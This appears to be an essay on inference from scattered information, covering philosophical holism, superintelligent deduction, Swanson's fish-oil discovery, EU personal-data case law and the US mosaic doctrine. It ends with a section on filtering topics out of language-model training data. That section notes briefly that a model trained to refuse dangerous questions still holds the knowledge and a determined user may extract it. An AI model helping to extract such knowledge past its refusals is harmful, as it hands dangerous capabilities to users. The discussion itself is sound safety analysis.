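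Peter Carruthers objects to the link between modules and encapsulation. In Fodor's sense, an encapsulated system can use no outside information while it works. Carruthers proposes a weaker sense, in which a system can use some outside information but not all of it. By this definition, the systems that form beliefs could be modules after all. He argues that they must be limited in this way because no mind could finish its calculations if it had to consider everything it knows.

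The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Carruthers has changed the meaning of "module", so Fodor's original conclusion stands. It also replies that, as Richard Samuels points out, a system can have access to a whole database without reading all of it. The effort of searching is a reason for a reasoner to use only a few facts at a time, but it doesn't follow that the other facts are inaccessible.

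Carruthers is still right that drawing on some outside information differs from drawing on all of it. Suppose one visitor to a library may enter only the botany room, while another may enter any room but has time to open only three books. Both will leave with a small part of what the library contains. A topic filter can keep astronomy from the first visitor by removing it from the botany room. The three-book limit does not keep any particular subject from the second visitor, because the books could come from any room.

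### Any belief, or all of them at once

To say that any belief may be relevant to a question means that no belief is excluded in advance. It doesn't imply that all beliefs are relevant at once, so that the answer depends on every one of them together, just as the fact that any resident of a town might have witnessed a theft doesn't imply that they all did.

The cases of the sun and the rabbit support the first claim, because they show that facts from distant fields can matter to a question and that people may find the connection only much later. But a few historical examples can't establish that every fact has such a connection with every question, as Fodor's "everything" implies. There may be no useful link, for example, between two coins tossed in different cities.

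The second claim has much weaker support. The dissertation *Contra Isotropy* (2002) attributes Fodor's holism to a picture of the universe as one connected causal system, and rejects that picture because ordinary people and scientists successfully decide what is relevant in ways that conflict with it. Their success is a good objection to the idea that a reasoner must weigh everything at once, but it does little to show that some facts can never turn out to matter. Biologists in 1862 were sensible to ignore the masses of atoms, even though those masses later turned out to bear on Darwin's theory.

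The property that Fodor named after Quine best supports the second claim. Le Verrier had good reason to keep Newton's law because it had worked for the other planets, the moon and the tides. Much of astronomy therefore counted in his decision. But he could rely on this general record without going through every observation behind it, and he would have kept the law even if nearly all of those observations had been missing.

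The same is true in probability. Most of the investigator's background knowledge makes no difference to a given calculation. Suppose that Ana's file also records the price of fish, the colour of the office carpet and the caretaker's birthday. After the news about the train, the probability that she is guilty is 71% with or without those pages. The investigator could lose almost the whole file and reach the same figure, as long as the page with the alibi remained.

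## How much a limited reasoner can extract

Ana's investigator needed only one page of the file, but somebody still had to find that page and see what it meant. Some writers have suggested that a good enough reasoner would need very little evidence. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Sherlock Holmes writes in a magazine that from a drop of water a logician could infer "the possibility of an Atlantic or a Niagara" without having seen or heard of either. Holmes claims only that the logician could infer that an ocean is possible. A drop shows that water exists and flows, but not how much of it there is.

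### A pebble and a falling apple

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, says he thinks a bolder version goes too far. It comes from E. E. Smith's science fiction, where a fully competent mind can reconstruct the whole history of a universe from a single object, such as a pebble. Many planets could produce the same pebble, so a mind couldn't infer the Earth's countries or politics from it, though Yudkowsky thinks it could infer the laws of physics and something about the mass of the pebble's planet. Similarly, a penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails, because heat and quantum effects swamp the pull. He prefers to say that everything is connected for purposes of inference, but some connections are much stronger than others.

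Earlier that year he had made a more striking claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. After a month and a half people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. Ten years of study leave two main theories: that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed rules. A second grid supports the five-dimensional theory, and by the fifth grid physicists can predict roughly what they will see. Humanity eventually outwits the senders, who suspect nothing because half a billion years of human thought take only three of their days.

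Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. For this to be true, the superintelligence would need prior knowledge or some other source of hypotheses, frames that contain enough information about gravity, and enough computing time to extract that information.

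The people in the story start with all of human mathematics and physics. For the ideal reasoner, Yudkowsky relies on Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its starting weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, so Titelbaum's point about starting points applies here too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. That change matters little for a long record, but it could matter a lot with three frames, because a difference of 20 bits changes the ratio between two hypotheses' starting weights by a factor of about a million.

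A reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis has general relativity on its list before it sees any frame of the apple. If Yudkowsky means only that the theory would be on the list, the frames contribute nothing. His claim is interesting only if the frames make the theory more probable than most of its rivals.

### What three frames leave open

In *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023), the physicist who writes as titotal disputes Yudkowsky's claim about what a superintelligence could learn from a few video frames of a falling apple. He takes the claim to be that the frames would make Newton's law of gravity a leading hypothesis and general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker than that. Titotal accepts that the first frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, it could infer that the apple is a solid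 object in three dimensions, and with a third frame it could notice acceleration. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

A reasoner seems to have enough bits to work with. An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 7.4 million bits, and the answers to 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of a billion hypotheses. Yudkowsky correctly says that a reasoner can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a bit eliminates something only if the rival hypotheses disagree about it, so a picture taken with the lens cap on eliminates very little, even though it has just as many pixels.

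An apple would fall the same way whether masses attract each other, the ground pulls on things with some unrelated force, or the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is 1:1, so the frames don't change their relative probabilities, however long the machine thinks. Two falling apples might even seem to count against Newton, since they fall side by side and don't move towards each other. titotal calculates that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took centuries of observations of Mercury and eclipse photographs showing that starlight passing the sun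 shifted by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

titotal had illustrated his essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and he reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The programs behind them contain neither theory of gravity. A machine that inferred general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

titotal's argument succeeds against the strong reading. The weaker reading has some support, because Einstein himself started from the fact that everything falls at the same rate, so a clever machine might have a reason to think of general relativity early. It would still need other data to find out whether the theory was true. titotal adds that a machine given all the experimental results could work out the laws far faster than humans did. This matters for containing information because real datasets often include such results.

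Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine infinite computing time in order to show how high the theoretical limit is. With any less, searching through every possible program is hopeless. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits, the length of a 25-character line of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10³⁴ years to test them all. Scientists never search this way, so they must have some other method of deciding where to look.

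### Knowing what to ignore

"Cognitive Wheels" (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates how hard it is for a limited reasoner to pick out the relevant consequences of what it knows. Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but didn't work out that the bomb would come out with the wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They then teach a robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences that it has found to be irrelevant.

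Dennett was writing about the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named in 1969. Their narrower version was how to describe an action in logic without listing everything it leaves unchanged, and logicians have since found workable ways to do this. Dennett asked how a reasoner can find the few consequences that matter without examining all the others.

Fodor connected the problem with isotropy. If anything a robot knows might be relevant, its designers can't give it a fixed list of topics to check. They also can't tell it to keep track of whatever changes. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and a robot that updated its beliefs about each of them would never finish. These changes obviously don't matter, but as with "grue", it is difficult to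 write a rule that excludes all such properties and keeps the ones that matter.

People manage everyday tasks with habits and rules of thumb, which work in familiar situations but can miss an unfamiliar connection. The frame problem therefore gives some protection to anyone who releases facts that could together reveal a secret, because readers may never think to combine them. A hint can remove that protection, because checking a suggested pair of facts may take an afternoon, whereas finding it among millions may take years.

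### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapt information theory to limited reasoners. Usable information is what a reasoner can extract from data with the computing power and methods it has. They describe the reasoner by a set of prediction rules, 𝒱. Each rule f takes the data, X, and assigns a probability to every possible answer to the question, Y. The reasoner may also ignore the data and make the same prediction whatever the data are.

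To score a rule, we take the probability that it gave to the correct answer and calculate the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability. A rule that gave the correct answer 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a rule that gave it 100% gets no penalty. The reasoner's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can achieve:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules f in 𝒱, of the average of log₂ (1 / f[x](y))

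Usable information is the reduction in this penalty that the data make possible, where ∅ stands for having no data:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the data are the results of the coin tosses in Lisbon and Oslo, and the question is whether the coins landed the same way up. One reader can use only one of the two results at a time. Either result alone leaves the probability of a match at 50%, so this reader's penalty is 1 bit with or without the data, and the usable information is 0. A reader who can compare the results has 1 bit of usable information. If a clerk compares them and passes the first reader a note that says "same" or "different", that reader also has 1 bit. The clerk had no data beyond the two results and only made the comparison that the reader could not. Such work can increase usable information,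 although it never increases mutual information (the data processing inequality).

Xu and colleagues use the RSA cipher to show how much less a limited reasoner can extract than an unlimited one. In a toy version, the two numbers used for encryption, 33 and 3, are public. To send the number 4, the sender multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. To work out that seven is the right number, an eavesdropper has to factor 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy with 33, but real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor those on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

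A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore turn the encrypted text back into plain text, so the two texts carry the same mutual information about any question. For someone who can read English but can't break the cipher, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. The one-time pad is different because even a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing from its ciphertext.

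Background knowledge can also make breaking the cipher unnecessary. An eavesdropper on the toy version who knows the message is either 4 or 5 can encrypt both numbers, get 31 and 26, and see which one matches the intercepted ciphertext. Practical systems mix random digits into the message to prevent this.

A reasoner who adds new rules to the old ones can predict Y from the same data at least as well as before, so the remaining uncertainty, H_𝒱(Y | X), stays the same or falls. The usable information can also fall, because a better reasoner may predict better even without the data. A meteorologist who already expects a storm gains less from the harbour's weather report than a tourist does. Someone protecting a secret should therefore consider how much uncertainty the reader would have left, as well as how much the data reduced it.

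Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing program, as an extreme case of knowledge created by computation. It learned from the rules of its games, without studying human play, and came to play better than any person. An unlimited reasoner could work out perfect play from the rules, so by Shannon's measure the training added no information, but for a player with limited time it added nearly everything worth knowing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, but caution that it doesn't show whether this structure will be useful for a given task. Perfect chess can be worked out from the rules of chess, but no amount of computing can work out from them who took the money from Ana's office.

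### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, a physicist turned library scientist in Chicago, showed that published papers can together imply an answer that none of them states. In people with Raynaud's disease, cold or stress tightens the small blood vessels in the fingers, and the blood stops flowing. A few papers reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells were stiff. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody seemed to have suggested in print.

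Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about the effects of fish oil on the blood and 34 about how similar changes might help patients. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such connections, describes a search from Raynaud's to "blood factors" and from there to articles whose titles didn't mention the disease. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main index of scientific citations, gives a similar account in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994). But Swanson later said he first found the connection by accident and developed the systematic method afterwards. He used Garfield's index to check whether researchers had already connected the two subjects. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and other papers did not cite them together.

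Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call such literatures complementary but noninteractive. They stress that combining them doesn't prove anything by itself. Thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, so thinning it might not help. Swanson had found a hypothesis worth testing, and the linking facts were in medical journals that anyone could read.

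Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

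In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) welcomed the first report of the trial as support for his idea. The support is real but limited. The researchers found no benefit for secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma. The groups were also so small that, if fish oil had made no difference, there would still have been about a 12% chance that at least five of those six improved patients were in the fish-oil group. The trial also didn't show which of Swanson's links mattered, because thinner blood, less sticky platelets and more relaxed blood vessels, all of which he had considered, could each improve blood flow in cold fingers.

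Swanson made such a find more than once. He later connected magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven indirect links, and he and Smalheiser count more than a dozen research groups that have since reported supporting evidence. The two also found a possible risk to patients. Doctors had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect link suggested that it could also worsen patients' mental difficulties.

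Such connections take a long time to find. The medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser searched held 8 million records in 1996, which makes 32 trillion pairs. At one second per pair, a reader would need about a million years. They argue that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature, while specialists read less and less outside their own fields. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter also headed *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, suggested looking for longer chains, with a third literature, on blood, in the middle. They admitted that this would multiply the hypotheses. If each step offers ten possibilities, two steps lead to 100 candidates and three steps to 1,000.

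Ranking the candidates by computer doesn't always help much. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked topics by how many intermediate topics they share with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a ranking based on mutual information put it 1,512th. Other programs did better. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the discovery using statistics on how often words occur in the medical records. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered it semi-automatically using statements that software had extracted from papers and an organised store of medical background knowledge. These researchers all knew the answer they were looking for, so their results don't show how often such methods find something new. They do show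 that, within three decades, computers could do part of the work Swanson had done by hand.

### Judgements with a date

A reviewer in 1985 could have read the 25 fish-oil papers and truthfully reported that nobody was using them to draw conclusions about Raynaud's disease. That report would have been out of date a year later, because by then someone had used the same papers that way.

Estimates of what physical evidence can show can go out of date in the same way. Yudkowsky mentions rapists who were convicted years later on evidence they hadn't realised they could leave. The type A bloodstain in Lempert's example was weak evidence, but in 1975 a laboratory could learn little more than the blood group from many stains. If the police kept the stain, a laboratory today might get a DNA profile from it that fewer than one person in a million shares.

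Experts can badly misjudge how long an encrypted message will stay unreadable. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. One of them estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers working over the internet factored it in roughly eight months and recovered the message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". They used faster computers and a method that mathematicians had invented since 1977.

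A judgement that data is harmless therefore applies to particular readers, with the knowledge and methods they have at a particular time. Whoever makes it can allow for likely progress, but the inventors of RSA understood their subject as well as anyone and were still wrong by a factor of more than a million billion. Some judgements do hold permanently. For example, a thief who has only the ciphertext from a properly used one-time pad will learn as little from it in a century as today. But few published documents can be proved harmless in this way, and a reader who can't use them yet can keep a copy for later.

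## How law defines protected information

Governments have to decide which information to protect without proof of what readers could do with the rest, and they usually start with the information's subject. EU data protection law covers information about people, with stricter rules for subjects such as health and religion. US classification rules list topics such as military plans and intelligence methods. In both systems, officials and judges later had to deal with people who could infer protected information from material that seemed to be about something else.

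### When information relates to a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained "relating to" in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The institute that ran the exam refused, arguing that a script is not personal data. The Court held that it is, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's script was linked to him in all three ways, since his answers showed what he knew about accounting, the institute used them to judge whether he was fit for the profession, and the result could affect his career.

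The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gave further examples in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026. Under the draft, a car's service record relates to the mechanic if someone could use it to find out how productive he is. Taxi locations relate to the drivers even if a company collects them only to plan routes, because the company could also see when drivers take breaks.

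The content test resembles philosophical accounts of subject matter. The purpose and effect tests depend instead on what someone does or could do with the information. The same car service record might therefore relate to the mechanic when his employer has it, but only to the car when a buyer does.

### Hospital records and a voter roll

Information that relates to someone is personal data only if that person is identifiable. Removing names often isn't enough to prevent identification, as Latanya Sweeney showed in the 1990s.

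A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 people. It had removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same three details beside each voter's name. She then looked for William Weld, the state's governor, who lived there. Six people on the roll had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code, so she could use these details to pick out his hospital record. The roll contained nothing about health and the hospital file contained no names, so the connection between Weld and his diagnoses was joint information.

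Sweeney's match was less certain than many retellings suggest. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out in 2012 that the voter roll left out nearly half of the city's residents, and one of them could have been another man with the same birth date and ZIP code. But newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay after he collapsed in public in 1996, which would have helped anyone check the match. Sweeney later estimated that birth date, ZIP code and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006.

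### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under EU law, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The CJEU applied this test in *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016) to dynamic IP addresses, the temporary numbers that internet providers assign to customers' connections. The German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' addresses. The government couldn't identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could.

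The CJEU held that the address was personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the provider's information, for example after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and work that the risk of it was insignificant. The provider's customer list links the address to a person, so the test is how easily the holder of the address could get that list.

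The EDPB's draft guidance lists what a holder should consider, including the cost of additional information, the technology available and its foreseeable development. If a recipient lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, that person's methods count too. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, which is hard to judge and can change.

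Whether information identifies someone depends partly on who reads it. The EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release accusing a scientist of fraud with research money. The release didn't name her, but it mentioned her nationality, the size of her grant and the fact that her father worked at the university. In *OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P, 2024), the CJEU held that a court deciding whether she was identifiable must consider whether investigative journalists could identify her, because press releases are meant for journalists, who have better research skills than the average person.

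### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The GDPR has stricter rules for certain categories of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU had to decide whether these rules also cover facts that a reader can only infer. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner.

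A reader who knows a person's sex can usually infer their sexual orientation from their partner's first name, because most first names indicate sex. The CJEU therefore held that publishing the partner's name counts as processing sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it extended this to inferences that are only probable, ruling that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

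These judgments protect people against inferences that almost anyone could make. The limits of that protection are less clear, since a surname can suggest a religion and a restaurant bill can suggest an illness.

### One file, two holders

Organisations often replace names with codes before sharing a file, and keep the key that matches codes to names. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the CJEU considered whether such a file is personal data for a recipient without the key.

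When the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code to which Deloitte had no key. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court sided with the SRB. On appeal, the EDPS (2025) pointed out that the law considers the means of identifying people that "another person" is likely to use, as well as those the organisation in charge of the data is likely to use.

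According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the code effectively prevents a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments, they may not be personal data for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty applied when it collected the comments, which were personal data for the SRB. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as making personal data relative to the holder, and the EDPB accepts this reading in its draft guidance.

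The EDPB adds that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the file to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the file is personal data for that recipient and indirectly for the holder too. A company that can't identify anyone itself must therefore still consider the background knowledge of those who might get the file from it.

### The proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) reproduces the wording. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. This rule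 about recipients conflicts with the EDPB's condition.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. In its announcement, *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB urged lawmakers not to adopt it because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the CJEU's judgments. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns that a company with detailed but coded records of people's activities could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, even if another company in its supply chain could identify those people by adding its own records.

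Supporters wanted clearer limits on the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) backed the new definition and a power for the Commission to specify when coded data fall outside the GDPR. It warned against letting the body that enforces a law be the only one to define its scope.

The amendment has not become law. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, rejected it and agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would instead add a separate Article 25a on when coded data are personal, in line with the SRB judgment and the EDPB's draft. The campaign group noyb reads the Council's text very differently and thinks it would regularly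 put user IDs and tracking IDs outside the GDPR (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The two readings are partly compatible, since a new article can change how courts apply a definition without altering its words.

On 24 November 2026, negotiations still could not begin without the European Parliament's position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected the negotiations to continue into 2027.

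### Is everything personal data?

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued in "The Law of Everything" (2018) that the existing definition is on its way to covering all information. One of her examples is Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where a project used cameras, sound sensors and other sources, including weather data, to predict and prevent trouble. The project used rainfall to assess and influence how people in the street behaved, so under the purpose test it relates to them, even though it isn't about anybody.

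Purtova thinks that as sensors and data analysis spread, any information could be used this way. The GDPR's demanding duties would then apply everywhere, and nobody could fulfil them. She proposes that lawmakers stop using the concept of personal data to decide where protection applies, and instead look for remedies for the harms that information causes.

One reply is that a broad definition is tolerable if the duties that come with it are flexible. The CJEU took this approach in *Nowak*, noting that the right to correct errors in personal data doesn't entitle exam candidates to correct their wrong answers afterwards. This flexibility helps with individual rights, but an organisation would still have to work out which duties apply to its rainfall figures.

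Another reply is that Purtova underrates the definition's limits. The EDPB says information relates to someone by its effect only if there is a concrete possibility that somebody will treat that person differently because of it. The person must also be identifiable. A weather service that doesn't know who was in the street can't identify anyone from its rainfall figures, so after the SRB judgment it has a good argument that the figures are not personal data in its hands.

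But this argument is weaker if the service sends its figures to the street project, because the EDPB's condition about recipients might then make the figures personal data for the service too. Purtova is probably right that almost any information could be personal data for somebody, but it isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The replies work as long as most holders lack the linking facts and can't easily get them or pass the information to someone who has them. Cheaper sensors and better analysis would make such holders less common.

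### Unclassified facts, classified together

American officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009 and still in force in 2025. They may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security.

Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information". For example, a naval base's food orders and staff holiday calendar might both be unclassified, but a document that combines them might show when the submarines leave. Officials could classify that document and leave the orders and the calendar unclassified.

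The rule covers what documents reveal together only if they are in the same collection, as the base's two documents are. A foreign analyst may also have satellite pictures, a telephone directory and information from a sailor. The government needed a broader argument to withhold single items that such an analyst could use.

### The mosaic argument

The argument developed in 1970s cases about intelligence agencies. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to write about the agency, and the government asked the courts to make him submit his manuscripts for review, as he had agreed to do. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court largely sided with the government. It thought judges were poorly placed to review whether an item deserved its classification, because a seemingly trivial fact may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view of the scene".

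The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm whose messages the NSA had acquired, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. The court wrote that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. A foreign agency that knew whose messages the NSA had intercepted, and how those people had sent them, might work out which channels the NSA was monitoring. The ruling left the plaintiffs without the evidence they needed to prove their claims.

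The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two members of the public had asked who worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into controlling human behaviour. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records. The CIA withheld the names of the researchers and of some of their institutions. The court allowed this, partly because a foreign agency could use an institution's name to find the researcher.

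The Court also gave an example of an innocuous fact that could do harm. If foreign agents learned that the CIA subscribed to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe, they could stop the journal from being a useful source, even though anyone could buy it. The justices concluded that judges owe great deference to the director of the CIA, who, unlike them, knows "the whole picture".

### Pozen's objection and the case for deference

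In "The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act", David Pozen (2005) examined how agencies use this reasoning. He accepted that it is essentially valid, since adversaries do combine small facts, but objected that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove. An agency can claim that any document might complete somebody's mosaic, and a judge who doesn't know the other pieces can't show that the claim is wrong. Agencies can then use the argument to justify withholding any record, which defeats the purpose of a law that gives the public access. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

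He was concerned with cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), an appeals court let the government withhold the names of hundreds of people it had detained in its investigation. The detainees were free to identify themselves, but the majority accepted that a complete list would give terrorists a composite picture of the investigation.

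Two other appeals courts had disagreed in 2002 about closing certain deportation hearings to the public. In both cases, the government argued that terrorists could use small details from the hearings to work out what the government knew. The court in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* accepted this, but the court in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* rejected it, partly because it could see no limit to the argument.

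The government has serious reasons for asking judges to defer. Its analysts know more than judges do about what foreign agencies have already collected. Explaining in open court how a fact completes a mosaic would reveal the missing information, and a mistaken release can't be undone. But an agency only partly knows what its adversaries know, and it has an incentive to overestimate their knowledge if a record would embarrass it. The Freedom of Information Act also lets judges inspect documents in private, which reduces the risk that explaining will disclose secrets.

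Pozen's objection is sound against the general mosaic argument. Some possible background knowledge connects almost any fact to any open question, so the possibility of a mosaic is no reason to withhold one document rather than another. The argument in *Halkin* was more specific because the court could say who might use the information, what they would combine it with and what they would learn. An agency that can tell a judge these three things, in private if necessary, has given a reason that doesn't apply equally to every record in its files.

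### Whose knowledge counts

In both bodies of law, whether information needs protection depends on what a recipient knows or can find out. EU law considers particular holders and the people they are likely to involve, and ignores means of identification that are unlikely in practice. The mosaic argument assumes a capable adversary whose files nobody in court has seen. An EU holder may therefore underestimate what a recipient can find out, while an American agency is more likely to overestimate it.

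The difference comes partly from what each law regulates. The GDPR imposes duties on separate organisations, so it can treat the same file as personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. An agency that releases a record under the Freedom of Information Act has to assume everyone can read it. An EU organisation that publishes a file is in much the same position, and the EDPB's list of potentially relevant readers includes investigative journalists, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Even then, the organisation has to judge how likely identification is, and neither it nor someone who claims the file is personal data can rely on the mere possibility. Both approaches differ from differential privacy, a mathematical condition that limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, whatever readers already know.

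The two laws also differ in how they account for time. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as technology improves and more information becomes available, so it advises holders to reassess anonymous data periodically. Under Executive Order 13526, officials must set a date or event for declassification and may not keep information classified indefinitely. A submarine's departure time is usually worth little to an enemy once the voyage is over, even if it has become easier to work out, whereas revealing a patient's diagnosis may still harm her decades later.

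## Language models trained on data with a topic removed

The developer of a language model can largely choose what the model knows, unlike an agency that releases a record, which can't choose what its readers already know. A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in the training text. Since almost all of the model's background knowledge comes from that text, a developer who removes a topic from it can remove many of the linking facts as well.

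Developers can remove a topic from training data to keep a model from learning dangerous information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model can't reveal material it never learned, but one trained to refuse dangerous questions still contains the knowledge, and a determined user may be able to extract it.

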